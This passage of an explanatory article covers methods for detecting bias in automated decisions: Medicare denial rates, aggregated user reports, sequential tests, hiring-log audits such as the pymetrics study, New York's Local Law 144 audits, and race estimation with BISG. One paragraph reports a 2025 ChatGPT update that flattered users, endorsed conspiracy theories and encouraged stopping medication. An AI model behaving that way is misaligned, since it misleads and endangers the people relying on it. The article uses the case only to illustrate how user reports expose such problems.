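The change in weighting alone can raise the denial rate. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8% of them, while Humana received 2.2 per member and denied 5.8%. With equal numbers of members, the two companies would together have denied 8.0% of requests. Averaging their rates by membership instead gives 9.3%, because UnitedHealth's members count as much as Humana's even though they made fewer than half as many requests.

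The drop in successful appeals is also hard to interpret. CMS appears to have clarified only in early 2026 that insurers should combine all levels of appeal, so some may have counted differently. The 2025 figures omit the share of denials that were appealed, so nobody can calculate worst-case bounds for that year.

### The case for collecting reports

Reports can alert people to problems that nobody thought to look for, which Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) call "unknown unknowns" in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. An auditor has to choose which groups and outcomes to compare before comparing selection rates, but a user can report a problem outside those choices.

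Their main example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Users complained online that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI hadn't identified the problem before releasing the update, and withdrew it about a week later. The company could see that it should act without knowing what share of conversations had gone wrong.

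Dai and colleagues recognise that this problem was unusually easy to publicise, because it affected all kinds of users and anyone could post a funny or alarming example. They therefore propose a formal system in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI product, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts when a pattern emerges.

Existing complaint systems differ in whether anyone looks for patterns across reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation resulting from these findings. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, exists to find patterns. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after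 a particular vaccine.

Reports can reveal disparities too. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to report, through a browser extension, YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were the worst affected. The volunteers were not a random sample of viewers, but a company could still use a finding like this to decide what to investigate next.

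Reports work best for harms that people can see, such as chest pain after a vaccination, and less well for a biased rejection.

### A test for over-represented groups

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test to detect disparities from reports. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system dealt with. A group that makes up 10% of loan applicants but files 20% of the reports is over-represented by a factor of 2.

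A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. To allow for this, the researchers define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the probability that someone files a report divided by the probability that someone suffers harm. Their Proposition 3.2 uses this ratio to set a minimum for a group's relative risk, meaning its harm rate divided by the rate for the whole population:

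- The group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the ratio for the whole population.
- The group is over-represented among reports by a factor of at least β.
- The group's relative risk is then at least β/*b*.

The factor by which a group is over-represented equals its relative risk multiplied by its relative report-to-incidence ratio. Dividing that factor by *b*, the largest value the relative ratio could have, gives the smallest possible relative risk. In the paper's example, no group's ratio exceeds the average by more than 25%, so *b* is 1.25. A group over-represented by a factor of 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, so it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

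The reports can't supply the value of *b*. The administrator has to assume it or estimate it from other evidence.

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator who checked the totals after each one would eventually see a pattern that was only chance. The researchers therefore use sequential tests, which limit the overall risk of a false alarm however often the totals are checked. One version tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that a group is over-represented. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group once the gambler's money has grown 290-fold.

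Dai and colleagues first tried this on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They set the threshold at a factor of 2, assuming that no group files false reports at more than twice the population's overall reporting rate. The betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk, and the test might have shown this sooner and with less data. But the researchers knew in advance which side effect to examine, whereas an administrator in 2021 would have needed doctors' case reports to suggest it.

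Their second experiment combined real mortgage decisions from 2019 with simulated reports. Harm meant being refused a loan despite having a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The researchers simulated three reporting patterns: refused applicants with healthier finances reported more often, all refused applicants reported, or those with healthier finances reported less often. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and ran each test 100 times with the reports in random order.

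| | Threshold of 1.2 | Threshold of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reports before the first alarm | 403 to 638 | 4,629 to 16,425 |
| Average relative risk of the first group flagged | 1.65 to 1.70 | 1.76 to 1.98 |

The table gives results for the betting version across the three patterns. This version usually found groups that did suffer more harm, even though many of the simulated reports came from people who hadn't suffered that harm. A quicker version of the test was less reliable. In one setting, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

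However, the simulations left out an important difficulty from the benefits agency example, where people who suffer the same harm report it at different rates depending on their group. In the simulations, two refused applicants with the same financial health always had the same chance of reporting, whatever their race, sex or age.

The agency's two groups each make up half the population. The first group files 200 of the 280 reports, or 71%, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.43. An administrator who assumed *b* was 1.25 would conclude that the group's relative risk was at least 1.14, and that the group was harmed more often than average. But its harm rate is 4% and the overall rate is 6%, so its true relative risk is 0.67.

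The proposition is correct, but the assumption about *b* is false. The first group files 10 reports for every 100 wrongful denials, while the whole population files 280 for 6,000, or about 4.7 per 100, so *b* must be at least 2.14. With *b* = 2.14, the minimum relative risk is 0.67, which equals the true relative risk and is no cause for alarm.

The second group, which suffers twice the harm, files only 29% of the reports. It is under-represented, so a test for over-representation will miss it at any threshold above 1. An alarm from this test is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one doesn't show that a group is safe. The fivefold difference in reporting is invented, but smaller differences can also hide unequal harm. Reporting rates of 11% in one group and 5% in another, the highest and lowest in the European surveys, could hide a twofold difference.

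### Estimating reporting rates from duplicates

An investigator who knew what share of harms each group reports could divide the group's rate of reported harm by that share to get its actual rate of harm. The hospital inspectors estimated how much harm went unreported by reading patients' records. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) instead uses only the reports themselves. It estimates how readily people report by using cases in which several people report the same event.

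Liu and colleagues studied residents' reports to city governments about problems such as fallen trees. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few fallen trees, or it may have residents who seldom report them. They prove that the city can't distinguish these explanations if it discards duplicate reports. Keeping the duplicates makes this possible, because the first report shows that a tree has fallen and the rate of further reports then shows how readily people there report it.

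The method assumes that people report an event independently of one another and at a constant average rate. To estimate this rate, the researchers count the reports that arrive after the first one and divide by the total time in which they could have arrived, usually until an inspector visits. Suppose 100 fallen trees each wait 10 days for an inspector after the first report, and 50 further reports come in. The rate is 50 reports in 1,000 days, or 0.05 a day for each tree, so a fallen tree would wait 20 days on average for its first report.

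Liu and colleagues analysed reports about street trees in New York from 2017 to 2020 and estimated that a typical hazardous tree was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements and sewers, the delays were 111 and 221 days. Residents reported faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population, even after the researchers accounted for the type and severity of the problem. In Chicago, reporting rates also varied widely between neighbourhoods, though some demographic patterns differed.

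New York neighbourhoods where people reported faster had slightly fewer reported incidents per tree, so a city that treated a low count as a sign of under-reporting would often have looked in the wrong places.

Private decisions rarely produce such duplicates. Many people can walk past the same fallen tree, but usually only one person receives a particular rejection. If that person and a relative or lawyer both complain, their reports aren't independent. Liu and colleagues say their method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat, because the people who might report them are likely to talk to each other.

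If an investigator treated the whole biased system as the event and every complaint about it as a duplicate, the number of complaints would depend on both how many people the system had harmed and how readily they reported it, so it would again reflect the product of two unknown rates. A fault that many people can see independently, such as a public chatbot's wrong answer to a common question, is more like a fallen tree.

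### What reviewing individual cases can and can't do

Incident review is good at finding rare, severe failures. If ten decisions in a million are catastrophic, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them, but a single report from a victim can start an investigation.

Reading a case can also reveal why something went wrong. In the 2019 denials, HHS OIG's reviewers found that some insurers required an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan, although Medicare's rules did not require one. Other insurers said a request lacked documents when the patient's existing records were sufficient. These files came from a random sample, but a reviewer handling appeals could have found the same causes. Correcting such a rule helps every patient it affects, including those who never appealed.

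People also need someone to review their own case. A patient gains little from learning that an insurer denies too many requests if the insurer still won't pay for the care. In 2024, appeals led insurers to approve about 380,000 requests that they had first denied, at least in part. Even a successful appeal can come late. The inspectors found that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five or six days on average.

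But correcting individual decisions can widen a disparity. If the benefits agency reviews all 280 complaints and reverses every wrongful denial among them, the harm rate falls from 4% to 3.6% in the first group and from 8% to 7.84% in the second. The second group's rate goes from twice the first group's to almost 2.2 times. The reviewers have treated every complainant fairly, but the disparity widens because the first group complains more and so benefits more from the reviews.

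Reviewers can also miss bias entirely if they judge each case on its merits. Suppose a lender's rules allow it to refuse anyone who doesn't provide a payslip. Its software makes an exception for 30% of such applicants in one group and 10% in another. Everyone it refuses for this reason did fail to provide a payslip, so a careful reviewer would uphold every refusal. The bias is in who receives the exceptions, and reviewers don't see those cases because the people who receive exceptions don't appeal.

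HHS OIG's review of skilled nursing care compared denial rates and found a large disparity that no single appeal could show. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, but 11% of requests from everyone else. The gap may have a sound medical reason, and the inspectors recommended that CMS find out whether it does. They also recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests.

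## What does a complete record of decisions show?

A decision log stores the inputs, scores and outcomes for the whole decision population. Anyone with a complete log can compare groups, as the inspectors did with nursing home residents and other patients. Each row of a hiring tool's log might give the application date, the job, the software version, the score, the result, and the applicant's race and sex if the applicant chose to report them.

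### How to audit a decision log

An auditor starts by defining which decision counts as favourable. This is simple if the tool outputs yes or no, but many tools produce a score or a ranking. One employer might interview everyone who scores above 50, and another only the top 20 applicants. The auditor should apply the cut-off the employer used, because two groups can have equal selection rates at one cut-off and very different rates at another.

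The auditor then sets the unit of analysis and removes duplicates, since one person submitting the same application five times shouldn't count as five independent cases. The auditor also chooses which decisions to combine. The Uniform Guidelines compare groups job by job, but a vendor's log may cover hundreds of jobs at many employers, so the auditor may be tempted to combine them all.

Within each job, the auditor calculates every group's selection rate and impact ratio, and then tests whether chance could explain the difference. The usual method is the pooled two-proportion z-test:

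z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The numerator is the observed gap, and the denominator is the gap that chance would typically produce if the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate. In that case, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, and by convention a gap that large is called statistically significant.

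For the earlier résumé screen, p is 0.48 and the denominator is 0.0071, so z is about 5.7. A gap is harder to detect when a job has few applicants. With 15 applicants in each group and selection rates around 50%, the gap would have to be about 36 percentage points for z to exceed 1.96.

Large logs create another difficulty. Among 1,000 jobs with no bias at all, chance alone would produce a significant gap against any one group in about 25. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction deals with this by tightening the standard. It uses p-values, where a job's p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor ranks the jobs from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives each a threshold, which is its rank multiplied by 0.05 and divided by the number of jobs. With five jobs, this might look as follows:

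| Job | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.021 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.05 |

Job C is the last job in the table whose p-value is within its threshold, so the auditor flags C and every job above it. Job D would have counted as significant if the auditor had tested it alone. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the jobs flagged this way will be false alarms.

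### Two jobs whose biases cancel

Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for two jobs, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for each.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 700 (70%) | 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Office job | 300 (30%) | 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The tool works against women in the warehouse job and against men in the office job. Both ratios are below 0.8, and z is about 9 for each, but an auditor who looked only at the bottom row would find no difference between men and women. A woman rejected for the warehouse job gains nothing from another woman's better chance at the office job.

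Combining data from two jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither of them. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants for one job and 30% for another, with no difference between the sexes. If 800 men and 200 women apply for the first job, and 200 men and 800 women for the second, the tool selects 54% of the men and 36% of the women overall. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67, although men and women had the same chance in each job. An auditor might still ask why so few women applied for the job with better odds, but the tool's scoring wouldn't explain that.

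Separating jobs leaves a smaller sample for each one, which makes the estimate of each gap less precise. An auditor can recover some precision by averaging the gaps across jobs. This average avoids the distortion in the second example, but opposite biases in different jobs would still cancel out, so the auditor also needs the separate figures.

### Four million applications through pymetrics

The largest published audit of this kind, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records from pymetrics, a company that built screening algorithms for employers and had already passed its own check. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

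Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The researchers followed pymetrics's usual practice and treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The average position received 2,404 applications, and the models recommended about 58% of applicants. The researchers think employers had so many applications that they very probably rejected most of those the models didn't recommend without reading them.

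The games don't reveal an applicant's name or school, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Its own researchers had compared selection rates across all applications and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined all the applications, with impact ratios of 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants relative to white applicants.

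They then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only where a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
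| Positions with adverse impact | 47 (5.32%) | 82 (10.62%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Extra recommendations at equal rates | 29,320 | 11,513 | 647 | 1,519 |

The last row gives an estimate of how many more applications from each group the models for those positions would have recommended if they had selected that group at the same rate as the most selected group. The estimate is 11,513 of 39,986 applications (29%) for Black applicants and 29,320 of 115,317 (25%) for Asian applicants. The Asian total is larger because many more Asian people applied.

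About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. The shares of applications are much higher than the shares of positions because the affected positions attracted more applications than average. The method partly explains this, because a gap of a given size is easier to confirm in a position with many applications. Some positions with few applications probably had equally wide gaps that the test couldn't distinguish from chance.

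Without the correction for multiple testing, the number of positions with adverse impact would have been considerably higher, at 136 for Black applicants and 75 for Asian applicants. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these uncorrected figures may matter just as much in enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

Grouping positions by broad occupation, such as management or sales, wasn't enough to reveal the problem. The ratios for Black and Asian applicants rose above 0.8 in every group except architecture and engineering. An employer that audited its tool by department could miss the same pattern.

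Differences between men and women were rare, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. But when the researchers combined race and sex, they found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. That figure needs caution because the comparison is always with the most selected group, and dividing applicants into more, smaller groups makes it more likely that one has an unusually high rate by chance. The z-test doesn't account for the auditor picking the comparison group after seeing the results.

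### People whom every model rejected

The pymetrics log also includes the same person's applications to different employers. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% all four times. If the four decisions were independent and each rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate in the data, only about 3% of people would be rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's rejection rate. At every number of applications, more people received no recommendations than this baseline predicted. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or only about 20 people, received no recommendations.

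The rejections were correlated partly because they were based on the same evidence. All positions had twelve games in common, and pymetrics stored an applicant's results and reused them for any further application within 330 days. More than one employer also used the same model in 42 cases, so a person could apply to two companies and receive the same score from the same model. By contrast, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if each decision were independent.

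Someone who fails everywhere might be applying for unsuitable jobs. To check, the researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models. They obtained results for 939 applicants, and each received a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers restricted the simulation to jobs that people with overlapping applications had sought, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

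No single employer's log would show this pattern, because each employer sees only its own rejections. Comparing selection rates between groups could also miss the people affected, because they needn't share a race or sex. The simulation was possible only because pymetrics had kept its old models and the applicants' gameplay data, so it could rerun decisions years later.

### Limits of the pymetrics data

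About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they couldn't count affected applicants who didn't report their race and couldn't test positions where too few applicants did. They could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for bias against Black applicants. The missing data could also make the rates too high or too low if people who report their race perform differently in the games from people who don't.

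The data are also international. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, though more than half gave no country. The researchers applied an American standard and American racial categories to all of the data, so not all 82 positions are potential cases under Title VII.

Employers used the scores in various ways, and some divided applicants into three or five bands. The researchers didn't know whom the employers finally hired. Human recruiters could have narrowed or widened the gaps among recommended applicants. The results may not apply to tools that read résumés or analyse video interviews, and no comparable data exist from other vendors. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage companies from sharing such data again, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

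### What New York requires employers to publish

New York City's Local Law 144 makes some employers publish a simpler version of this audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law bars employers from using a covered hiring or promotion tool for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

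*§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York requires the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The federal guidance of 1979 didn't require the combined figures. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 to publish the result and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply.

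If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the sample median. An employer's real cut-off may be much higher. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each scores above the median, but the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, which includes 14% of the first group and 6% of the second. The published ratio would be 1.00, but the ratio for interviews would be 0.43.

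The auditor may also combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* in the Rules of the City of New York lets an employer rely on a combined audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Under DCWP's guidance, the employers need not have been filling the same type of position. The warehouse and office jobs could therefore appear in a published audit as a single ratio of 1.00. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data this way, and recommend that auditors report each position separately.

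### What 116 published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. In 62% of the audits, they couldn't tell which job the employer used the tool for.

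Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. An audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, some for very small groups, and the rules don't require a significance test for each one, so the figure doesn't mean that half the tools were biased. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the group with the highest selection rate. Auditors evidently disagreed about which groups could serve as the basis for comparison.

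When audits combined data from several employers, it was often impossible to tell how much came from the employer that published the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports seemed to include results from the same analyses. Someone applying to JetBlue could read its report without learning how JetBlue's applicants had fared.

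About 16% of the reports relied on test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The city has set no standards for such data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Random scores should show little difference between groups whatever the tool does, so these audits probably contain no information about bias.

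The most common problem was missing demographic data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, but they are not allowed to use software to estimate a person's race.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change each ratio. The city's worked example illustrates the method. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. According to a note below the example, the audit leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. Suppose race is missing for all 250.

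| Assumption about the 250 people | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are Black | 170/640 selected: 0.51 | 420/640 selected: 1.27 |
| 38 are Black, the same share as among known applicants | 170/428 selected: 0.77 | 208/428 selected: 0.94 |

The low figures are the results if the tool rejected all the missing Black applicants, and the high figures are the results if it selected them all. The rates for other groups stay the same. Even under the milder assumption in the second row, the true ratio could be below 0.8.

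In the published audits with enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. Under the milder assumption, the figure was 28%. These are worst cases, and a tool is unlikely to have rejected every Black applicant who left the form blank. But the employer knows how many people with missing data the tool selected, and publishing that number could narrow the range considerably. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the law require this.

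### Employers decide whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. *§ 5-300 Definitions* in the Rules of the City of New York defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and give the same applicant the same score, yet only one would need an audit, because the other gives the interview slightly more weight than the score. Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and applicants can't check that judgement.

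For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers. The researchers also wrote to employers to check their results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

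Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. Nobody can therefore calculate a rate of non-compliance from public information.

Employers that publish may also have better results than those that don't. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. In a related study, however, employees of auditing firms said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website, though it may have stopped using the tool. The published audits therefore come from a self-selected group of employers, just as complaints come from a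 self-selected group of applicants.

### People and facts missing from the log

Even a perfect log covers people only once they enter the system. Employers also use software to search résumé databases and invite people to apply, and Local Law 144 doesn't cover this, according to DCWP's guidance. If this software invited mostly men, 900 men and 100 women might apply for a job. A screening tool that then selected half of each group would have an impact ratio of 1.00, even though far fewer women had been invited to apply.

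Others apply but never receive a score. Bommasani and colleagues removed unscored applications from the pymetrics data. This had little effect on the size of the dataset, but such cases could matter a great deal elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people with a disability start a game-based test, and 300 give up because they can't use the controls. If the tool selects 350 of the 700 who finish, the selection rate calculated from the log of scores is 50%. Among everyone who started, the rate is 35%. An employer can correct this error by logging every application from the moment a person opens it.

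A log also doesn't show whether rejected applicants could have done the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability and no evidence of how well the game scores predicted performance at work. Their figures are enough to justify an investigation under the traditional American approach, but not to establish whether a gap was unlawful. More rows from the same log wouldn't help, because an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

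## How can bias be measured when race or sex is not recorded?

The pymetrics data lacked the race of most applicants, and many organisations record nobody's race. US credit card companies and car lenders must be able to show that they don't discriminate by race. But *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) points out that they may not ask applicants their race unless answering is voluntary and the answer can't affect the decision. Health insurers have faced a similar restriction, since they could ask new members but not existing ones.

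A system that has no data on race can still produce racial disparities, because other inputs vary with race. If a lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, it will approve a smaller share of applicants from a poorer racial group. Without data on race, the lender can't measure the gap.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

The most common way to fill this gap in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two kinds of census data, the frequency of each surname within each racial group and the racial make-up of each neighbourhood:

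Pr(R | S, G) ∝ Pr(S | R) × Pr(R | G)

R is race, S is surname and G is neighbourhood. The symbol ∝ means the auditor calculates the right-hand side for each racial group, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an applicant lives in a neighbourhood where 30% of residents are Black, and has a surname shared by 0.4% of Black Americans and 0.1% of other Americans. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the neighbourhood gives 0.004 × 0.3 = 0.0012 for Black residents and 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007 for other residents. The probability that the applicant is Black is 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.0007), or 63%.

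A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names, which identify Black Americans better than surnames do. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black Americans as among others, the probability that the applicant is Black rises to 0.0024/0.0031, or 77%.

BISG assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race. BIFSG assumes the same of first names. This is not strictly true, partly because relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

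### From probabilities to a disparity

Assigning each person to their most likely group and then comparing selection rates can give badly wrong results, as Chen and colleagues show with an example. Suppose 100 people from a rich area and 100 from a poor area apply for loans. One racial group makes up 70 of the applicants from the rich area and 30 of those from the poor area, and the rest belong to a second group. The lender approves everyone from the rich area and no one from the poor area.

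The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points. But an auditor who knows only people's addresses would assign everyone in the rich area to the first group and everyone in the poor area to the second, and would find a gap of 100 points.

Two other methods keep the probabilities. The weighted estimator counts each person partly in each group, so an applicant with a 63% probability of being Black counts as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of an applicant from another group. If pᵢ is person i's probability of belonging to a group, and Yᵢ is 1 if the lender approves them and 0 if not, then:

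group's estimated rate = Σ pᵢYᵢ / Σ pᵢ

The rate for everyone else uses 1 − pᵢ in place of pᵢ, and the estimated disparity is the difference between the two rates.

The linear estimator instead fits a straight line, Yᵢ = α + βpᵢ, to the outcomes. The slope β estimates the disparity because it is the predicted difference in outcome between someone who certainly belongs to the group and someone who certainly doesn't.

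The table shows the results of all three methods for three lenders, with the same two areas as before. Lender A is the lender described above. Lender B, also from Chen and colleagues, favours the second group within each area, and Lender C favours the first. Gaps are in percentage points.

| | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates in the rich area (first group, second group) | 100%, 100% | 70%, 80% | 60%, 50% |
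| Approval rates in the poor area (first group, second group) | 0%, 0% | 20%, 30% | 55%, 45% |
| True gap | 40 | 10 | 12 |
| Likeliest group | 100 | 46 | 9 |
| Weighted estimator | 40 | 18.4 | 3.6 |
| Linear estimator | 250 | 115 | 22.5 |

The weighted estimator is correct if people with the same predicted probability get the same outcomes on average, whatever their actual race. Lender A meets this condition because it treats neighbours alike. The linear estimator is correct if, among people of the same race, the predicted probability is unrelated to the outcome. At Lenders A and B, approval depends so heavily on the area that this condition fails badly, and the linear estimates exceed 100 points.

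Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, work out the error in each estimator for a large sample:

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | p)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, p | B)] / Var(p)

D is the true disparity, the group's rate minus everyone else's, and B is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. The first covariance is positive if group members have the outcome more often than other people with the same predicted probability. The second is positive if people with higher predicted probabilities have the outcome more often than others of their own race.

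If the two covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. For Lender C, the estimates are 3.6 and 22.5, and the true gap is 12. If the signs differ, both estimates err in the same direction, as they do for Lender B, where both overstate the gap. An auditor therefore needs evidence about the signs before treating the two estimates as limits on the true gap.

Real data show similar errors. Chen and colleagues estimated race from neighbourhood alone for about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had also reported their race. Assigning people to groups overstated the disparities between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted estimator understated them. Raising the probability threshold for assigning someone to a group from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of unclassified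 applicants from 6.5% to 63%.

These errors have legal consequences. According to Chen and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's BISG analysis supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, and the case was controversial partly because the method appeared to overstate disparities.

McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, instead assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded ways. Comparing neighbours with different surnames avoids confusing race with the wealth of an area. But the assumption could fail if, for example, surnames reflect national origin and a lender treats people of the same race differently based on that origin.

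### Bounds without these assumptions

An auditor can also calculate the range of disparities consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) derive bounds on these disparities in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, including bounds on gaps in true positive rates (the share of qualified people a system accepts).

In the rich area, 30 of the 100 applicants belong to the second group. Lender C approves 57 applicants there, who could include anywhere from none to all of those 30. In the poor area it approves 48 people. At least 18 of them must belong to the second group, because the first group has only 30 applicants there, and all 48 could. Overall, the lender approves between 18 and 78 of the second group's 100 applicants and between 27 and 87 of the first group's 100. The gap could be anything from 69 percentage points in favour of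 the first group to 51 in favour of the second.

For Lender A, the same calculation gives exactly 40 points, because everyone in an area gets the same result. The bounds are also narrow when names and addresses identify race almost perfectly. Otherwise they can be as wide as the worst-case bounds for Medicare denials.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not collect data on taxpayers' race. In a 2025 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Elzayn and colleagues examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS had audited 780,627 of them, or 0.53%, not counting research audits.

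BIFSG estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and where they lived. First-name frequencies came from mortgage applications, surname frequencies from the census, and racial make-up from census areas that typically have 600 to 3,000 residents. The average probability was 12.2%, which matched the Black share of the US population. But only 4.4% of taxpayers had a probability of 90% or more, so anyone who counted only those taxpayers as Black would have missed most Black taxpayers.

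To test the estimates, Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. The predicted probabilities were generally close to the true proportions but seemed somewhat too low for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers.

Both covariances were also positive in the matched records. Black taxpayers faced more audits than other taxpayers with the same predicted probability, and people with higher predicted probabilities faced more audits than others of the same race. The true disparity should therefore lie between the two estimates.

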